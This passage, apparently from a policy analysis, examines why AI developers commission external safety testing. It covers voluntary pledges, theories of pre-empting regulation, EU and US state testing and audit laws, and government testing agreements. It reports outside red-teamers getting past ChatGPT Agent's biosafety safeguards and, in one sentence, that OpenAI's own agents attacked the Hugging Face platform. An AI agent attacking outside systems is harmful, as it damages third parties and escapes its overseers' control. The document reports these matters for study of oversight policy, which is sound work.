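Several findings from external tests have affected what developers released, as we would expect if developers test in order to learn. Sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's engineers used the findings to make fixes before the launch. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards and both institutes' work on Anthropic's also led to changes while products were still in preparation.

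In their 2025 accounts of this work, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports that an outside finding delayed or cancelled a release. OpenAI promises to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions", but its examples are the revised gpt-oss procedure and expert ratings that formed part of the evidence for two launches. Similarly, after reviewing one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected changes to the report but not to any product. It published its assessment of the original text along with a second one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions.

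The lack of a reported delay is weaker evidence than it may seem, because confidentiality agreements limit what testers can disclose and a company may quietly move a date that it never announced. A developer can also fix a product at any time if it runs on the developer's own servers. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the two flaws while testing the released version, and users had the fix soon afterwards. Delay matters more for open-weight models such as gpt-oss, because nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI did spend weeks on outside review of that model.

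Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain by a need for outside expertise. In September 2026 the company withheld the model from UK AISI's pre-release testing, though the institute was to receive it later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. At first, only selected American organisations could use the model. A year earlier, Anthropic had praised the institute for finding weaknesses that its own staff then fixed. A need for expertise would have been a good reason to have the institute test a powerful new model, so other considerations, probably including relations with governments, must have counted for more.

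### Why not hire the experts?

Even if specialists find important flaws, they may not need to be outsiders. Developers can afford to employ biologists and hackers, and employees already have the deep access that OpenAI made special arrangements to give UK AISI. Insiders can also be better attackers. In Anthropic's 2022 study, the company's own staff found a type of attack that was missing from nearly 39,000 attempts by paid outsiders.

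The objection that developers could hire these experts themselves fails for nuclear weapons, because a former weapons scientist would still have to keep the secrets. External testers can also work with several companies. CAISI and UK AISI have attacked the safeguards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and can use what they learn at one when they test the other. A company's own employee rarely sees a competitor's unreleased defences.

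For most other skills, the sceptic has a good case. Developers could hire people like the 16 biosafety researchers, and probably use outsiders for convenience, since they may need them for only a few weeks before a launch. Outside testing is then an ordinary purchase of specialist labour, which is no reason to let the specialists publish anything or to call them independent.

Hiring more staff does not give a developer independent testers. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. With that much to spend, Anthropic could hire a large testing staff of its own. It says that embedded evaluators can identify blind spots and that they make its accountability "more verifiable". Its own employees could not do the latter as convincingly. How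 much outsiders add to accountability depends on whether the developer can control what they see and publish.

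## The critics' account: voluntary testing as a substitute for binding law

A developer may benefit from hiring outside testers even if it controls what they see and publish, because legislators who hear that outsiders test the models may see less need for a law. Critics suspect that the voluntary pledges developers have signed since 2023 are mainly meant to have this effect. Economists had already described the same strategy in polluting industries.

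### How a voluntary step can head off a law

In a 2000 paper, the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled a contest between firms that pollute and consumers who want less pollution. The firms first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. The consumers then decide whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If they do, the two sides lobby over how strict the law will be; otherwise, the voluntary cut stands.

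A voluntary cut leaves consumers with less to gain from a law. Suppose that a campaign would take 10 units of money and effort and win them a law worth 30, so they will campaign. If the firms first make a cut worth 20, a law would add only 10, which is no more than the campaign would take. The consumers then have no reason to campaign, and the firms have no reason to cut further. If campaigning were harder and took 25 units, a cut worth 5 would be enough to prevent it.

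The same reasoning applies to a developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing law would cost it $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, so the expected cost is $30 million. If spending $5 million on voluntary testing lowers that chance to 20%, the expected total falls to $25 million, a saving of $5 million. Spending more than $10 million for the same reduction would leave the developer worse off on average.

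The public does not necessarily lose when firms act voluntarily to head off regulation. In the model, consumers forgo a campaign for regulation only when it would not leave them better off, and both sides save the cost of the fight. Maxwell and his co-authors identified conditions under which everyone gains. They also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, was greater.

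The reassuring part of the theory fits AI less well because it assumes that consumers know how much the firms have cut. A legislator can't easily tell whether evaluators had two days with a model or two months, or whether they tested the version that the company released. If a pledge makes the testing sound more thorough than it is, legislators may not pass a law that would have been worth the effort.

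### Three pledges and their verbs

Developers have made three joint pledges that mention outside testing. In July 2023 President Biden announced commitments from seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

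| Pledge | Wording on outside testing | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Companies "commit to internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" | Before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" | Part of a risk assessment that companies carry out before deployment and at other stages |
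| White House Accord, September 2026 | Each company "should", the signatories "believe", "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" | None given |

The 2023 wording is the firmest because the companies commit to an action and a deadline, but it leaves almost everything else open. O'Brien and Miller noted in their report on the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House said that independent experts would carry out part of the testing, but a developer could keep this promise by having an independent consultant of its choice run a brief test.

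In Seoul the companies promised to assess their models' risks, but they were much vaguer about using outsiders to do it. They said they "should" consider outside results "as appropriate", and they agreed to explain how outsiders are involved in their assessments, "if at all". They separately endorsed external red teaming as good practice.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin examines the Accord's verbs. He used to help negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, and the law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a clause that relies on them. The Accord's signatories use "will" only when they promise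 to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The Accord does have one firmer passage, in which the signatories call the controls and audits critical and then state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. A company that hired no auditor would therefore break its word without breaking a rule. The signatories also set up no common auditor and chose no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

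In 2023 the companies promised tests of AI systems before release, but the Accord also has an outside auditor assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This could be more valuable than a quick test before launch because it covers how a company supervises its models during training. But a company could comply by having one review a year and release several models between reviews without letting any outsider test them.

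Both pledges call for independent outsiders, but the Accord also calls for an independent committee of the company's board to receive the auditor's reports. Sanger (2026) writes that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts with the power to blow the whistle. The clause on outside assessment mentions neither embedding nor whistleblowing, so Sanger seems to be describing what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised separately that month.

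### What OpenAI offered in 2025

Weak wording does not rule out good intentions, since companies often avoid firm promises about methods that are still changing. Two documents support the critics more directly. In them, OpenAI proposed that states should count voluntary work with the federal government in its favour when writing their laws.

The White House asked for advice on its AI policy in February 2025. Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied on 13 March. His first proposal was a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies. Officials would get information and access, including facilities to test models on secure federal premises. OpenAI described this as extending a tradition in which government receives such access "in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from state bills. It counted 781 such bills that year.

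OpenAI's proposal would have protected companies that volunteered for federal partnership from liability, including through pre-emption (a federal override) of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as an example of such a rule. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. The proposal would therefore have exempted participating companies from the kind of law that made outside scrutiny compulsory.

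Contemporary reporters read the proposal the same way. Insurance Journal (2025) described it as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. Google also asked for federal pre-emption, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, and Just Security found that pre-emption was a common theme of the submissions. OpenAI's proposal stands out because it offers access to models as part of the exchange.

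OpenAI made a similar proposal to California that August, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on frontier developer transparency. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to consider developers compliant with state requirements if they sign a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately because it had already committed to working with CAISI.

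Lehane gave a serious reason for this in the letter. Some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise that states lack, so he argued that states should encourage developers to work with the agencies that have them. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with federal help supports him on that point. In a post explaining the letter, OpenAI (2025) also argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

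But the two routes to compliance differ. The European code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law, so a developer that signed it would still answer to a regulator. An agreement with CAISI is voluntary, and the letter did not specify how much testing the agreement must include, whether it must happen before release, or what a developer must do about a bad result. Private testing by federal officials also would not serve the same purpose as SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

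The pseudonymous blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the weakest of several sets of rules. That is a fair description of the federal route. Newsom signed SB 53 into law the following month.

These documents show that OpenAI's policy staff saw voluntary testing as something they could trade for lighter regulation, but not that the company tested its models for that reason. OpenAI had used outside testers since 2019 and had started working with the federal testing institute in 2024, before it proposed either bargain. A company's lobbyists would naturally cite good practices it already had.

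Later events also count against the critics' reading. Congress had still not passed a federal AI framework in September 2026, so OpenAI never got the legislated relief it had asked for. It still let CAISI examine ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and gave METR extensive access to GPT-5.6 Sol a year later. If OpenAI had made testing conditional on relief from state law, it would probably have cut back on testing.

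### Developers that ask for binding rules

According to the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation, voluntary testing benefits a developer because it makes a binding law less likely. A developer following this strategy should therefore not ask for such a law, but two of the leading developers have.

Anthropic argued in 2024 that third-party testing should become a legal requirement for the most powerful models. The requirement would have applied to Anthropic itself, and the company proposed it well before the incidents of 2026 made regulation popular.

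OpenAI later came to support binding rules. On 9 September 2026 Lehane, who had signed both of the 2025 proposals, wrote that AI systems' growing role in building their successors "demands more than voluntary commitments". According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, he called for national rules that would include testing standards and independent assessments, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that the request included mandatory pre-deployment evaluations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), OpenAI also said that voluntary standards between companies should complement government oversight, not replace it.

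OpenAI changed its position on state law too. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during development. In September it endorsed four more California bills. It admitted that it had not supported some of them before and had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

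Defenders of the developers can also argue that voluntary pledges often form the basis for later laws. Legislators cannot sensibly require a test that nobody knows how to run, and voluntary work produces the methods and trained evaluators that a law would need. The signatories of the 2023 commitments said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the Accord, the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

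Critics respond that a company risks little by calling for a law that is unlikely to pass. In September, Congress had only a few months left in its session, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post endorsed no particular federal bill, although one was available. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a bipartisan draft in June, the same week that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework.

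OpenAI's support for the California bills was a stronger commitment, because those bills had already reached the governor. Newsom signed two of them on the day of the announcement. One sets up a process for designating independent evaluators, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but neither requires a developer to commission a test.

A different objection is that established companies may want strict rules because rivals would struggle to meet them. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made this point about OpenAI's August request for more regulation in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argued that extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller companies and create a "moat" around OpenAI, but added that the protections might also be necessary.

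The moat argument holds that OpenAI wants a rule because it would hurt competitors. This does not support the claim that developers test to avoid law, since it implies that OpenAI wants the rule. The argument is also weaker against OpenAI's September proposal, which would concentrate the duties on a small group of frontier laboratories and spare start-ups.

The timing of OpenAI's change is more awkward for the company, because it publicly asked for stricter rules in August and September, after learning that its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. By then regulation looked more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it. Still, this suggests that OpenAI was preparing for a law more than hoping to avoid one. The critics' account therefore explains OpenAI's position in 2025 better than its position in 2026, and it never explained Anthropic's position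 very well.

### Whether the pledges displaced legislation

A pledge can take the place of a law even if the companies that signed the pledge would have accepted the law. The record on this differs sharply between 2023 and 2026.

The Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, so the companies knew that binding rules might follow. The order came within months and required developers to share safety test results with the government, until Trump repealed it on the first day of his second term. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters recognised that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", which was why Biden followed up with the order. Although Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies, he also said that the federal government will need to act again.

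The companies' commitments did not prevent an executive order, if any company hoped they would. Their effect on Congress is harder to judge. Congress passed no AI safety law after the commitments, but it had passed none before them either, and it has many other reasons not to act.

In 2026 two supporters of light regulation, President Trump and his former AI adviser David Sacks, used the Accord to argue against the need for stronger measures. Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other" and called the pledge "morally binding". Sacks praised it as better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen.

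David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the Accord "is no substitute for hard law". He worried that it gives companies a lot of freedom when new generations of models arrive only weeks apart. In the same report, carried by KSL, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now helps run the AI Now Institute, said that self-regulation had "failed to work" and that the 2023 commitments at least had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

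Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, raised the problem that evaluators can come under undue pressure from the company that hires them. A law could address this by deciding who appoints and pays evaluators, but a voluntary pledge leaves that to the company, however well it is worded.

Robinson's criticism is persuasive about what the Accord can achieve but less useful in explaining why developers signed it. Trump had already rejected regulation, so developers did not need an accord to persuade him against it, and OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules only three weeks earlier. The administration had at least as much to gain. After a summer of incidents, it could point to an agreement with the companies without regulating them. Members of Congress who wanted regulation then had to argue for it when a safeguard already appeared to exist.

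Some developers went much further than the pledges require, which they would not have needed to do if testing were only a political signal. The 2023 pledges would not have obliged OpenAI to give UK AISI unreleased safeguards and months to attack them, and the Accord did not oblige Anthropic to give up its veto over METR's findings. The desire to avoid law may well explain why developers sign pledges together, in public and in loose terms, but it does much less to explain the deepest tests. Those tests required more from developers than legislators had asked for, and few legislators could have distinguished them from shallower ones.

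## The compliance account: preparing for laws that are expected

Even a developer that cannot stop a law, or doesn't want to, has a reason to arrange outside testing before the law takes effect, because testing takes time to set up. The developer must find evaluators, negotiate confidentiality and build a secure way for them to reach an unreleased model. In their paper on evaluator access, Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's staff may have no experience with such safeguards, and that the people who do have it may be busy. Good evaluators are also scarce. Starting early lets a developer choose among them and make mistakes before a regulator can punish it. It may also let the developer influence the rules, since officials who write a standard look at what companies already do.

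How well the compliance account explains developers' use of external testing depends on what the laws require. A law could require developers to have outsiders test a model, submit to an audit, or disclose whether outsiders took part, and developers would prepare differently for each. The European Union has chosen testing, while American states have mostly chosen disclosure.

### The European duty to use outside evaluators

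The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following it comply with the Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. This spares signatories some paperwork and legal uncertainty.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. The tests must cover "systemic" risks, which include help with biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Signatories must finish the assessment, including the external tests, before they put the model on the market.

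Under one of two exceptions, a developer may skip outside evaluators for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that the developer knows well and has found acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant dangerous ability, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. A flagship model that outperforms all earlier models would rarely qualify, but a smaller and cheaper version might.

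The other exception applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. During drafting, the European think tank interface had proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. The final text largely follows that proposal but adds the exception for similar models.

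Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information and time. Depending on the risk, access can include helpful-only versions of the model and its internals. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

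### American duties to disclose and to submit to audits

California's SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that involved none can comply by saying so. But companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage these risks, so they have a reason not to exaggerate a brief consultation.

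An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include this requirement. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without strong outside verification the state will be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

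New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's summary from December 2025, still listed an annual independent audit among the Act's duties. An amendment published by the New York State Senate replaces the Act's original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer to California's law, with enforcement delayed until January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that neither state's final law requires a third-party audit.

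Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, and the first of the three to require an annual independent audit, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies have time to prepare, because the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law begins to take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

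In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues quote the statute as requiring an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore checks whether the company has the framework and procedures that the law requires, and need not test a model.

California's AB 1405 puts its duty on AI auditors instead. It sets up the state register, which they must join by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

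Congress has considered a bill closer to the Illinois model. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. Verification bodies licensed through the Commerce Department would check that the companies were reducing catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues reported that the bill still had not been enacted in October 2026.

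| Text | What it requires about outsiders | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories have independent evaluators test models, with two exceptions | Duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers disclose how they use third parties and how far evaluators took part | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Transparency duties close to California's, with no audit | Enforcement from January 2027 |
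| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers describe their use of third parties and undergo an annual audit | Audits from January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register; developers have no duty to hire them | Registration by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Licensed bodies assess very large developers every six months | Bill, introduced July 2026 |

Each duty creates demand for different people. Testing under the European code requires specialists who can draw out a model's dangerous abilities in the weeks before each major model's release. An annual audit requires people who can read internal records and interview staff, which a consulting firm may do well without querying the model. Disclosure creates demand only if customers, investors or officials care about what is disclosed.

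Hiring SecureBio to test a model for biological risks helps a company prepare for the European code but does little to prepare it for the Illinois law. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to what an Illinois auditor would do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader move from self-reporting to independent verification. If that is right, a developer that expects more such laws has reason to commission reviews of its conduct as well as tests of its models.

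### Whether testing followed the legal calendar

If developers test mainly to prepare for legal duties, testing should rise as a duty approaches and fall when one disappears. US policy allows a partial test of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results with the federal government if they trained models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

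Outside testing did not visibly fall after the repeal. UK AISI, CAISI and several private teams all tested OpenAI's products between May and August 2025. But the repeal is a weak test of the compliance account. The order required companies to report red-team results but not to use outside testers, so its repeal removed no duty to hire them. The European duties were also due to begin that August, so a company preparing for them had no reason to stop outside testing.

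UK AISI's work is harder to explain as compliance. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter remarked that the institute has no regulation to enforce. OpenAI's months of cooperation with it make sense as legal preparation only if OpenAI expected the institute's findings to influence regulators elsewhere.

The start of the European duties provides a more direct test. Anthropic, a signatory of the code, released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the month after the duties began. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate the model, according to Charnock and colleagues. This is at most about a quarter of the 20 business days that the code gives as an example.

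The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the code's period includes designing and debugging a test, and evaluators with ready-made tests may need less time. The Commission also couldn't yet enforce the rules. But a company that was using the year before enforcement to practice complying would probably have come closer to 20 days. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that some recent evaluations had allowed longer periods and access to models' reasoning, but that evaluators still generally got days rather than weeks.

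There is little evidence from after August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September, but this followed a summer of security incidents, and the code doesn't call for employee-level access. Anthropic's decision that month to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI is weak evidence either way. The model went first to selected American organisations, so the European duty, which applies to models placed on the EU market, may not have covered it.

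Outsiders could also find it hard to see a change in practice, because signatories may send their reports to the AI Office through a secure channel. It is also unclear how closely the office can check the reports. In 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to "dramatically increase" the office's funding and staff, and supported a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people.

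Anthropic and Accenture are probably not building their evaluation business mainly to prepare for the Illinois audits, although their five-year investment plan runs past 2028. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies. An evaluation practice that a developer helps to fund may not meet that condition.

### Companies' practice as the source of the law

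Testing practice resembles the law partly because legislators copied companies. According to SB 53's opening findings, major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law also lets a company make its disclosures inside a system card. OpenAI had described outside testing in its GPT-4 documents in March 2023, more than two years before SB 53 passed. It therefore had little to change, but it could hardly have been preparing for SB 53 at the time.

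Companies that adopt a practice early can influence what a law later requires of everyone. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the European code repeatedly refers to the "state of the art". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in August 2025 that there were no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities and that its member companies differed in their aims and approaches. Until independent standards exist, what the leading companies do will largely determine what counts as good practice.

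The code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match best practice, the least demanding of these, to querying the model with minimal information about it, and the state of the art to partial access to its internals. If developers keep access shallow, regulators may come to accept that as normal. Rivals will find it harder to claim that deeper access is impractical if one developer provides it. The code is already used to assess companies it does not bind. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's requirements with models from eight developers, three of them Chinese.

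Developers also try to shape the standard directly. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold is the death of 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms, such as those from AI used in hiring. But the figures closely match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic may have been following an existing law as much as inventing a convenient standard.

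### What developers' own frameworks promise

The leading companies' safety frameworks leave the use of outside evaluators to the companies' own judgement. A company preparing for a legal duty to use them might be expected to write that duty into its own rules. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's policy provides for tests by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase about external evaluations. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". The Anthropic and Google DeepMind versions date from 2026, after the European duties had begun.

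OpenAI's condition resembles the code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator, but it doesn't require OpenAI to look for one. The phrase "as appropriate" is looser still. A signatory of the code must give the AI Office a specific reason for not using outside evaluators, while these frameworks don't limit when a developer can deem outside testing inappropriate.

The vagueness extends well beyond outside testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, so lack of know-how doesn't fully explain the low scores. The researchers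 also found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without a clear justification.

A developer preparing for the law might still make vague promises on a lawyer's advice. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A firm promise to commission outside tests could therefore expose a developer to a fine that a rival with a vaguer framework would avoid. The scores also measure what companies have written, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what the companies do. For example, OpenAI gave METR deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, though its framework promised nothing so specific.

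The cautious wording will matter more once the Illinois audits begin in 2028. An auditor will be able to tell whether a company used outside evaluators. But if the company used none and its framework promises them only "as appropriate", the auditor will have little basis for finding that it broke its own rules.

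## The government bargain: sharing models in return for partnership

A government can reward or punish a developer without passing any law. It buys software, holds secrets that developers need, controls exports and decides whom to consult when it writes policy. On the bargain view, a developer lets officials test its models early in return for a good relationship with an institution that has these powers.

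Officials also benefit from seeing a model weeks before release, because they have time to protect government computers against the attacks it makes possible. They also learn how their country's companies compare with foreign ones. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, includes "the state of international AI competition" among the things that testing helps the government understand. A developer that only wanted to find flaws in its product would have no reason to help the government make that comparison.

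### What developers stand to gain

The best-documented benefit is access to secret knowledge, since Anthropic relied on the government's nuclear weapons experts to build its nuclear classifier. Another possible benefit is sales to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a memorandum of 5 June 2026 in which President Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI products during procurement. A company whose models CAISI already knows may find it easier to sell to the government, but any claim that testing has won a particular contract would be a guess.

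The evidence that leading developers get a say in policy is stronger. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the same three companies later commented on a draft of the testing framework. But they are among the largest developers, so officials might have consulted them even if they had not shared their models. Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting on the finished framework, though neither was among the five companies with publicly known CAISI agreements that May.

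### From Bletchley to the joint tests

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A group of governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed there that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release, particularly for dangers to national security. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify which versions companies would share or how early. Britain launched UK AISI at the same time, but the institute had some difficulty getting access to models at first.

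The American institute that became CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The companies would give the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

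The American and British institutes still published results. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. Within about a month of each release, they published a technical report comparing the new model's abilities in fields such as biology and hacking with those of earlier models. These reports were voluntary, and neither the officials nor the companies had a duty to continue them.

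Britain has tied testing to partnership more openly. It signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both covered the use of the company's models in public services and cooperation with UK AISI. A developer can therefore expect some commercial benefit from good relations with the British government, but the memoranda do not make that benefit depend on submitting any particular model.

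### New agreements after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. At first Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses. The model alarmed the Trump administration, which had until then mostly left developers alone.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities.

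According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, a company can withdraw from these agreements at any time, and CAISI cannot block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless kept testing with the institute under two presidents with very different views on AI. We would expect this from companies that want good relations with whoever is in power, but companies that valued CAISI's expertise would also have stayed.

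The Commerce Department soon removed the May announcement from its website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions about the removal, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The programme seems to have continued. The three companies lost little publicity from the deletion because the press had already covered the agreements, so they had little reason to object even if they had joined mainly for publicity.

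### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing advanced models for hacking ability. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, while CISA protects civilian ones. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

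The process works in stages:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model that does becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
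4. The developer and officials choose those partners together.

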